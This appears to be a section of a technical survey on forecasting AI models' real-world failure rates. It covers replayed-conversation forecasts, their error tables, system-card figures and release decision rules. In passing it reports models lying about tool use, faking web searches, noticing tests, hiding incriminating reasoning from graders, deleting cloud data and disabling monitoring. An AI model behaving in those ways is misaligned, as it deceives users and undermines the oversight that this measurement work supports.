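In a test on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures were sorted into 538 kinds, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. The rates in the running example are far lower, but the method can reach lower limits with more sessions. It can also use a model as a grader, provided that people check some of the model's labels and every true failure has a chance of being checked. In one version, this reduced the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

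The guarantee assumes that test sessions are drawn at random from the mix of tasks the model will meet in use. The experiment met this assumption because the recorded sessions themselves served as the mix in use. Li, Hays and colleagues also allow the test mix to differ if the developer knows the density ratio for every task and the ratio has an upper limit. A developer who deliberately tests some tasks more than others can meet this condition if they know the mix in use, but the developer considered here doesn't know it.

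A weaker limit on the failure rate still holds if there is a cap on the density ratio, which is how common a task is in use divided by how common it is in testing. If the chance of a new kind of failure is at most 1,000 per 100,000 sessions on the test mix, and no task is more than five times as common in use as in testing, the chance in use is at most 5,000 per 100,000. This limit does not cover tasks that never appear in testing.

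## Single-figure forecasts from replayed conversations

A developer can avoid much of the mismatch between test prompts and real ones by testing a new model on real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for this called Deployment Simulation, which gives a single forecast for each kind of failure. OpenAI also compared its forecasts with the rates it measured after release, and that comparison is the best published evidence of how accurate such forecasts can be.

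### How the replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of failure. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
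5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The forecast combines the old model's prompt mix, D(h), with the new model's chance of failing on each prompt, p(h). It will be wrong if users send the new model a different mix, or if the model behaves differently in the replay than in use.

The method has advantages over hand-picked test prompts. The developer doesn't have to guess which prompts will cause trouble, and ordinary prompts count in proportion to how often people send them. Replays are also hard for models to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional test sets. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore be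 more likely to misbehave in a replay than in a conventional test.

Replaying conversations is harder when the model uses tools, because it might actually delete a file or send a message. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real continuation and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the second model a copy of the code, the original conversation and examples of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

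Each replay covers only one reply, and the earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model. The forecast therefore leaves out any effect the new model's earlier replies would have had on the user. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### How close the forecasts came

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 of the conversations came from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast 20 categories of failure for each of the last three models. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively, but fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

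The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for six of the GPT-5.4 categories. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
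| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best when forecasting lies about tools. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. A developer who saw that forecast before release could have investigated or delayed the model. For calculator hacking, the replay predicted a large fall but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

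Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between the predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the method can distinguish common failures from rare ones. But correlation doesn't measure whether the forecasts are at the right level, and it would still be 0.91 if every forecast were halved. The median error is more informative. OpenAI reports it as 1.5×, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

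Williams and colleagues also tested whether the replay method could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. In the 13 comparable cases where the observed rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay method predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts did so 7 times.

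Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism test prompts, so the test predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10. Over all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Being too insensitive to register any extremism is a real weakness in a test, but the replay's advantage is smaller on both of these counts than in the 12 to 7 result.

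A simpler forecast is that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The replay did not outperform this forecast in the main statistical test, which scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). A few common failures largely determined the average. The replay lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, so leaving out either category would have changed the overall result considerably.

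The replay forecast was closer than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference is expected, because a forecast of no change does badly wherever the change is large, and nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. However, a developer deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know about large changes, which the previous model's rate cannot predict.

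### The history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes that had made the replay look better than it was. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

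| Version of the forecasts | Better than the previous model's rate | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Williams and colleagues say no one should call the final comparison with Challenging Prompts confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts in the table were made before release, and they didn't clearly beat either rival. The later versions are evidence that a better replay might do so.

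The method that the replay was compared with was also fairly weak. Williams and colleagues converted scores on Challenging Prompts into rates in use by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the replay had forecast 12.0.

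The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Williams and colleagues calculated that any new kind occurring at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies would almost certainly appear ten or more times in their sample. They then assumed that the audit never misses anything that appears ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit would have found one fairly common misbehaviour, calculator hacking, before GPT-5.1's release.

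### Multiplying a test failure rate by expected usage

Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing multiplies the failure rate on 90 test prompts by expected usage, so it needs no real conversations. At Gemma's 14.14% rate of failing to refuse, a million queries would produce about 141,000 incidents.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show how far such a forecast can be from the failure rate in actual use. Williams and colleagues report both that rate and the rate on Challenging Prompts.

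| Category | Failure rate on Challenging Prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 | Test rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

For a million replies, the test rate would predict 210,000 cases of harassment, while the observed rate implies about 634. The test rate would predict no cases of extremism, while the observed rate implies 46. OpenAI chose these prompts because they are difficult and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the two columns shouldn't be expected to match. No single correction factor would fix the mismatch, because the ratio between the two rates varies so much by category. The model failed more often on the violence prompts than on the sexual content prompts, yet in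 use, sexual content failures were eight times as common as violence failures.

For a general chatbot, replaying real conversations is clearly the better way to get a single figure.

### What the error bars cover

Williams and colleagues put error bars of one standard error on their charts of forecast and observed rates, and these bars cover only sampling error. An accurate forecast should usually fall within about two standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error combines the sampling error in both.

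The table shows this comparison for three categories, assuming 200,000 replays per forecast, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, and 700,000 replies per observed rate.

| Category | Forecast, per 100,000 | Observed, per 100,000 | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 0.8 |
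| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 26.9 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 2.4 | 14 |

Sampling error could easily explain the difference between the forecast and observed rates for lying about tools, but not for the other two behaviors. The standard error is only a rough guide for calculator hacking, because that forecast came from only about three flagged replies. However, the exact 95% interval for three failures in 200,000 ends at 4.4 per 100,000, and the observed rate was eight times higher than that upper limit.

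On the same assumptions, nine of the 20 forecasts missed by more than two standard errors, when chance alone would produce about one. A reader who treated the error bars as the full uncertainty would therefore have been misled in nearly half the categories.

The comparison also uses the same GPT-5-based graders for the forecast and the outcome. If a grader misses 30% of harassment in both, the forecast can match the observed rate perfectly while both are too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from a fixed measuring procedure that may be imperfect. The check after release is a good test of whether OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag, but it can't reveal errors the graders make in both samples.

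### Errors from the replay and from the prompt mix

A forecast can miss because the replay is unrealistic or because the prompt mix changes. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and prompt mix are the same, so any difference between the replayed and observed failure rates, apart from sampling error, must come from the replay. They then compared GPT-5.4's replayed failure rate on its own conversations with its rate on GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays use the same system, so the difference comes from the prompts.

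The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves users. They say they have since fixed this difference.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It also provides some evidence about how much the prompt mix changes between releases. A developer who took 2.5× as a limit on that change would turn a forecast of 20 per 100,000 into a range of 8 to 50. But the limit comes from a single step between two similar models. Williams and colleagues caution that their results aren't evidence that forecasts would stay accurate for a model with a quite different ability, such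 as using a new kind of tool.

The two errors can also cancel out. If an unrealistic replay halves the failure rate on a given set of prompts, and the old prompts are twice as likely to cause failures as the new ones, the forecast will be exactly right by luck. The next forecast might have neither error, or both in the same direction. A developer should check each source of error separately, even when the overall forecast looks accurate.

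The rate being forecast also changes over time. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rates over two weeks, starting a week after its release. For earlier models, the typical category's rate varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A forecast for one two-week period may be wrong for the next, and Williams and colleagues now think replaying only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

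### Public conversations as a substitute

An outside auditor cannot see OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested how well an auditor could do without them by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their chats be published.

Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would fail less often in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two or more years old and came from people who had agreed to make them public.

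*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. Replaying WildChat conversations even reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in actual use. The errors were much larger for failures linked to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

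Auditors are also at a disadvantage because they lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when judging whether the model deceived the user. Williams and colleagues found an average error of 3.1× for deception failures without that reasoning and 2.5× with it, though the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat also provides a rare measurement of how much failure rates can differ between two groups, in this case ChatGPT's users and WildChat's volunteers. The same model answered both sets of prompts, and similar graders judged the replies. The measured rates differed by a factor of up to 11, so a developer should hesitate to assume that unseen traffic fails at most five times as often as seen traffic. The factor of 11 includes errors from the replay and from small samples, so the prompts alone may account for much less. But unseen business traffic may differ from ChatGPT's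 seen traffic even more than WildChat's ordinary chats do.

### The traffic left out

Besides the opted-out users, temporary chats, and business and API traffic mentioned earlier, Williams and colleagues excluded OpenAI's own employees, Codex traffic and conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They applied the same exclusions when they measured the rates after release, so a forecast can match those rates exactly and still be wrong for the excluded traffic. They acknowledge that the rates best represent the filtered traffic, and write that readers should treat the forecasts as "estimates conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

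The paper doesn't report how much traffic its exclusions remove. The table shows how unseen traffic could affect GPT-5.4's harassment rate if the observed rate of 63.4 per 100,000 is exact for seen traffic. The middle column assumes nothing about unseen traffic, and the last assumes that the model fails at most five times as often on unseen traffic as on seen traffic.

| Unseen share of traffic | Range with no assumption, per 100,000 | Range with a cap of five times the seen rate, per 100,000 |
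|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| 1% | 62.8 to 1,063 | 62.8 to 65.9 |
| 5% | 60.2 to 5,060 | 60.2 to 76.1 |
| 10% | 57.1 to 10,057 | 57.1 to 88.8 |
| 25% | 47.6 to 25,048 | 47.6 to 126.8 |
| 50% | 31.7 to 50,032 | 31.7 to 190.2 |

The unseen share depends on which traffic the developer's claim covers. If the claim is about consumer chats in ChatGPT, the only missing traffic is from opted-out users, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. If the claim is about "GPT-5.4", all of the excluded traffic is missing, including API and Codex traffic. OpenAI could calculate both shares from its own message counts without reading any private conversations. Publishing them would let readers find the right row of the table and choose their own cap.

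### How OpenAI's system cards report the rates

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Its 2026 cards have used replayed conversations to estimate failure rates, mostly as single figures. In March, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later observed 63.4 per 100,000. The forecast was far less precise than its four decimal places suggest.

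OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) puts the harassment rate at about 0.056% of replies, or 56 per 100,000, again without an interval in the text. But it calls the method "still experimental" and warns of "sometimes significant biases". It also explains that the figure is for the model alone, so other safeguards should lower the rate users experience.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models. To check the replay method, OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and compared the results with its original replies. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour.

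A chart shows the range of errors that chance alone would produce 90% of the time. With 20 flagged replies in each sample, for instance, that range includes gaps of up to about 1.7×. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large for chance to explain. The chart helps readers judge the replay, but it doesn't give a range for 8.6 or account for changes in the prompt mix or any of the excluded traffic.

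For most purposes, OpenAI now compares two replays instead of relying on either figure alone. It replayed the same kind of conversations through GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and tested whether the rates differed. This cancels any error that affects both models equally, much as comparing Models C and D on the same mix cancelled most of the uncertainty about adversarial prompts. The test found changes in two of the disallowed content categories. Sexual content rose 40%, to about 70 per 100,000, and poor mental health responses fell roughly 40%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two such findings could easily be due to chance.

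The harassment figure fell from 56 per 100,000 in the earlier card to 8.6 in the later one, three months apart, but the two figures may not be comparable. In between, OpenAI changed its replay system so much that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at release in September, by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), graders flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135%), a drop of 53%. Serious misbehaviour includes deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. The card's text gives no interval for any of these figures, although the card gives 95% intervals for some tests of resistance to adversarial prompts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter public summary, gives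 the result only as "roughly half as many flags".

The published counts are enough to calculate the sampling error. The 95% interval for Astra's rate is about 43 to 88 per 100,000 tasks. Assuming the two counts are independent, the drop is between about 30% and 69%. So the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

Differences in grading could matter more. The grader relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information. If the grader caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour and raised no false alarms, the two models would have equal rates of serious misbehaviour if it caught only 42% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI found were usually visible without the reasoning, but it is more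 plausible for subtle deception. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

### Ranges built from past errors

A developer with a record of forecasts and outcomes can use its past errors to put a range around the next forecast. Unlike a confidence interval, this range allows for every kind of error that has affected past forecasts, including unrealistic replays and changes in the prompt mix. It differs from an identified range because it relies on the future resembling the past and is meant to contain the true rate only most of the time.

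The GPT-5.4 forecasts provide 20 past errors, each expressed as a factor. The smallest is 1.0, the nineteenth smallest is 3.5 (extremism) and the largest is 21 (calculator hacking). If the next forecast is like these, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 possible positions in this ranking, and in 19 of them it is no larger than 3.5. Dividing and multiplying the forecast by 3.5 therefore gives a range with about a 90% chance of containing the observed rate. For a forecast of 20 per 100,000, the range is 5.7 to 71.

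A 95% range has to include the largest error, which widens it to about 1 to 414 per 100,000. A single bad miss in 20 causes that widening, so a short record can't support high confidence without a very wide range.

The published figures also allow a rough test of this method. Williams and colleagues list forecasts and outcomes for nine categories of disallowed content in both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The largest of the 18 forecast errors was a factor of 4.0. Ranges extending by that factor above and below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts for the same categories would have contained all nine observed rates. The range for harassment, for example, would have been about 9 to 147, and the observed rate was 63.4. But for calculator hacking, which is not one of the nine, the range would have ended at 6.8 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2. The earlier errors on disallowed content did not show how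 far off the forecast would be for this failure, which depended on simulating a web browser.

These ranges fail when the next forecast differs from the earlier ones in an important way. A new model might attract different users or have new tools. The developer might also change its replay system, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Even an improvement makes the old record less relevant, and the developer has to collect new outcomes to learn how large the new errors are. A record of 20 errors from one release is also less informative than it looks, because a single fault in the replay can affect many categories.

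If a developer releases only models with low forecasts, some of those forecasts will be low by mistake, and the developer will never see outcomes for the models it held back. The forecasts for released models will therefore tend to be underestimates. Of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, 12 were too low and 7 were too high, which is too even a split to show whether this happened.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so the forecast would usually be zero. Multiplying that forecast by any past error would still give zero.

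Above all, the record contains only errors that OpenAI's own graders labelled in the traffic it could see. A developer who wants a range for all traffic has to add an assumption about unseen traffic. If 20% of traffic were unseen and failed between 0 and 5 times as often as seen traffic, the 90% range of 5.7 to 71 per 100,000 would become 4.5 to 127.

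## Deciding on release from a range

A developer whose range runs from 4.5 to 127 failures per 100,000 messages still has to decide whether to release the model. The range is enough to decide if every value in it leads to the same decision, though people often object that a range can't guide the choice. Manski's *Acceptance speech* (2026) for an economics prize mentions the related claim that policy makers are unwilling or unable to cope with uncertainty. When different values in the range lead to different decisions, the developer also needs a rule for choosing.

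### When release pays

Suppose every message brings a benefit B and every failure does harm H. If the failure rate is r, releasing the model is worth B − H · r per message, and holding it back is worth zero. Release therefore pays if r is below the threshold

t = B / H.

The examples here use a threshold of 100 failures per 100,000 messages, which means that one failure does as much harm as 1,000 messages do good. If the harm from one failure counts as one unit, releasing the model is worth 100 − r units per 100,000 messages, where r is the number of failures per 100,000 messages. Release gains 68 units if r is 32 and loses 332 if r is 432.

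Choosing t is a value judgement that a developer has to make even with a point estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

In the running example, capping the failure rate on unseen traffic at five times the seen rate gave a range of 32 to 72. Every value is below 100, so the developer should release the model. With only the hard-test cap, the range was 32 to 432, and the better choice depends on where in that range the true rate lies. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning the decision maker can list the possibilities but can't credibly assign them probabilities. Manski accepts that nobody can show a choice under ambiguity is optimal, only that it follows from a reasonable rule.

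### Three rules

Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the developer releases only if the upper bound U is below t. With a range of 32 to 432, releasing could lose up to 332 and holding back loses nothing, so the developer holds back.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best choice for the true failure rate. The shortfall is the action's regret. If the developer releases a model whose rate is above t, the regret is r − t, which is at most U − t. If it holds back a model whose rate is below t, the regret is t − r, which is at most t − L, where L is the lower bound. The developer picks the action with the smaller maximum, so it releases if

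U − t < t − L, which means (L + U) / 2 < t.

The developer compares the midpoint of the range with the threshold. For a range of 32 to 432, the midpoint is 232, which is above the threshold, so the developer holds back. The true rate could be as much as 332 above the threshold but at most 68 below it, so releasing risks a larger loss than holding back.

The third rule is to maximise expected value. The developer chooses a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate u in unseen traffic, and releases if the expected overall rate under that prior is below t. The overall rate in the running example is 32 + 0.2u, so the expected value of u has to be below 340. Every prior leads to release when the range is 32 to 72, but the decision depends on the prior when the range is 32 to 432.

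| Prior for the unseen rate, per 100,000 | Average unseen rate | Average overall rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 40, 10% chance of 2,000 | 236 | 79 | Release |
| Any value from 0 to 2,000 equally likely | 1,000 | 232 | Hold back |
| Evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 4 to 2,000 | 321 | 96 | Release |
| Evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 40 to 2,000 | 501 | 132 | Hold back |

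The last three priors might all pass for neutral statements of ignorance, yet they lead to different decisions.

### Releasing to some users

A developer can also release the model to a randomly chosen share δ of users. If the failure rate is too high, the largest regret is δ(U − t), from the users who got the model. If the rate is acceptable, the largest regret is (1 − δ)(t − L), from those who didn't. Raising δ increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

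δ = (t − L) / (U − L).

For a range of 32 to 432, the share is 68/400, or 17%. This reduces the largest regret to about 56, from 68 if the developer holds back completely. The share comes from a special case of Manski's formula for dividing a population between two treatments, and he compares such a division to an investor's diversification.

The other two rules generally don't lead to a partial release here. Under the worst-case rule, every additional user adds to the possible loss, so the developer releases to no one. Under the expected-value rule, the expected gain or loss is proportional to the number of users, so the developer releases to everyone or to no one unless the expected value is exactly zero.

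| Cap on the unseen rate | Overall range, per 100,000 | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret, all or nothing | Minimax regret, share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 to 72 | Release | Release | 100% |
| 600 | 32 to 152 | Hold back | Release | 57% |
| 2,000 | 32 to 432 | Hold back | Hold back | 17% |
| None | 32 to 20,032 | Hold back | Hold back | 0.3% |

### Dependence on the ends of the range

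The worst-case rule can block almost any release. If a model never failed in seen traffic but 20% of traffic was unseen, the no-assumption range would be 0 to 20,000 failures per 100,000. The developer would hold the model back at any threshold below 20,000, however many clean responses it collected.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a stronger result for a planner who has to choose a plan before seeing the data. If the status quo has a fixed value, always keeping it is optimal under the worst-case rule, whatever the data show. That plan guarantees the fixed value, and a plan that sometimes adopts the new policy can guarantee no more, because it could do so after a misleading sample. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. A developer who applies the rule only after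 calculating a range can still release, and would do so at 32 to 72.

Minimax regret is less cautious than the worst-case rule, but the last row of the table shows that it also prevents release when the range is very wide. Both rules use only the ends of the range, however implausible those ends are. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, object that planners who use such rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. In the running example, that arbitrary choice is the cap on the unseen rate. The developer releases under the worst-case rule if the cap is below 340 per 100,000, and under all-or-nothing minimax regret if it is below 680.

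A criminal justice example shows how much minimax regret can depend on what is missing. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) uses records of young male offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them. Of those confined, 23% committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41% of those not confined. If judges had assigned sentences at random, the better policy would be to confine nobody.

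If we assume nothing about how offenders would have responded to the other sentence, confining everyone would keep between 3% and 92% of them from reoffending, and confining nobody would keep between 36% and 47%. The largest regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining nobody, so minimax regret favours confining everyone. It favours the sentence whose effect is less certain because the middle of that sentence's nearly uninformative range happens to be higher than the success rate of the familiar sentence.

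For rare failures, the same feature counts against release because the midpoint of the no-assumption range is implausibly high, as noted earlier. A developer should therefore justify a cap on the unseen rate before applying minimax regret.

### The case for using regret

Minimax regret has one clear advantage over the worst-case rule when a new model would replace an old one, because the worst-case rule's choice can depend on whether the developer counts total failures or changes from the old model. Models C and D, compared earlier on the same uncertain prompt mix, had upper bounds of 44.3 and 43.1 failures per 100,000. Suppose the two are equally useful and a developer already uses Model C. If it applies the worst-case rule to total failures, it switches to Model D, which has the lower upper bound. If it applies the rule to changes from Model C, it keeps Model C, because switching could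 add 2.06 failures per 100,000.

Minimax regret gives the same answer either way. Switching could add at most 2.06 failures, while keeping Model C could miss a reduction of up to 5.25, so the developer switches. Anderson and Zachary likewise find it attractive that regret is unaffected by costs that are the same whatever the planner chooses.

They also raise the statistician Herman Chernoff's 1954 objection that, under minimax regret, adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose the failure rate is between 32 and 152, and the developer can also retrain the model. Retraining would gain 30 if the rate is 152 but lose 10 if it is 32.

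| Action | Value if the rate is 32 | Value if the rate is 152 | Largest regret without the retraining option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 68 | −52 | 52 | 82 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 68 | 68 |
| Retrain | −10 | 30 | Not available | 78 |

The developer releases the model when retraining isn't an option, but adding that option makes the developer hold the model back, even though it doesn't choose to retrain. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for projects could exploit this by adding proposals. A team inside a company that wanted to stop a release could likewise do so by adding options.

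Manski replies that breaking this principle matters only if it reduces welfare. When minimax regret picks out a single action, no other action is at least as good in every case and better in some. The rule also satisfies a weaker principle, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes among its axioms. Under that principle, adding an option that is never strictly the best can't change the choice among the original options unless the new option is chosen. Adding retraining can change the choice in the example because retraining would be the best action at 152. Manski's defence is reasonable for a developer working alone, but a company with competing teams should fix its list of options before anyone calculates regrets.

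### Using partial knowledge of the probabilities

Anderson and Zachary point out that any rule that doesn't imply probabilities will sometimes break a principle that many people consider rational. Expected value also lets a developer give little weight to the top of a very wide range. Manski objects that people often have no credible prior and that statisticians have not agreed on a default one.

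A developer can use a set of priors instead of choosing one. Anderson and Zachary describe a version of the worst-case rule in which the planner limits the probabilities of the scenarios and prepares for the worst expected outcome within those limits. Suppose the company's experts agree only that unseen traffic has at most a 5% chance of failing more than 200 times per 100,000, and that it can't fail more than 2,000 times. The highest possible average for the unseen rate is then

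0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 290,

and the highest average overall rate is 90. Every prior within those limits leads to release. If the experts would only accept a limit of 10%, the highest average would be 108, and some priors would favour holding back. The limit has to be below about 7.8% for all of them to favour release. Experts may find it easier to agree on such a limit than on a complete prior. Whether a public report should contain priors at all is a separate question.

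### When harm is not proportional

All these calculations assume that twice as many failures do twice as much harm. If large losses matter more than equally large gains, minimax regret still leads to a partial release, but to a different share of users. Manski gives a formula for when welfare is the logarithm of total value. Suppose what people already have is worth 400 on the scale used here. A full release would then leave them with 468 at the bottom of the 32–432 range and 68 at the top. With his formula, the share of users who get the model falls from 17% to 15%.

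Squaring the regret does not change the decision when the developer knows the range exactly, because the same action minimizes the maximum regret either way. Squaring matters when the developer estimates the range from a sample. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that the minimax rule for average squared regret then always involves a partial release, however narrow the range.

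A more serious problem arises if harm doesn't fall with the number of users. One attacker with access to a model might do as much damage as thousands. In the extreme case, releasing to 17% of users brings 17% of the benefit and all of the harm. The value of this release is then 17 − 32 = −15 even at the bottom of the range, so holding back is better at every possible failure rate.

For harm of this kind, who gets access matters more than how many people get it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory's choice between releasing a model to everyone and giving it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. The defenders' welfare depends mainly on the gap in capability between the two sides. When both sides move from GPT-4o to the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent but the defenders' welfare barely changes. The parameters come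 from a panel of language models, so the result illustrates the argument but does not measure the benefit of a real release.

### Learning from a staged release

A staged release can also provide data. Manski suggests recalculating the range after each stage and using it to adjust the share of users who receive the release, which he calls adaptive diversification. Software companies already release products in stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) gives the example of Apple's App Store, which lets developers release an update over seven days. The paper proposes setting the size of each stage to control the chance of exceeding a fixed limit on harm.

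That approach requires the company to see the harm. Suppose a full release would bring 10 million messages in its first week, so a 17% release brings 1.7 million. If the company sees 80% of those messages, and the ones it sees fail at a rate of 40 per 100,000, it finds 544 failures. The total could be anywhere from 544 to 7,344, depending on the unseen traffic. At the end of the week, the range is still 32 to 432 per 100,000, and the recommended share is still 17%.

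Suppose customers grade three-quarters of the unseen traffic themselves, as in the earlier example, and report a failure rate of 60 per 100,000. With the hard-test cap of 2,000 on the rest, the overall range becomes 41 to 141. Its midpoint is 91, so minimax regret now favours release if the choice is all-or-nothing. If the developer continues in stages, the recommended share rises to 59%.

This works only if the early users' traffic resembles later users' traffic, which choosing the early users at random would help to ensure. Random selection also partly answers an ethical objection to treating similar people differently. Manski notes that everyone then has the same chance of getting the new treatment, although the outcomes still differ.

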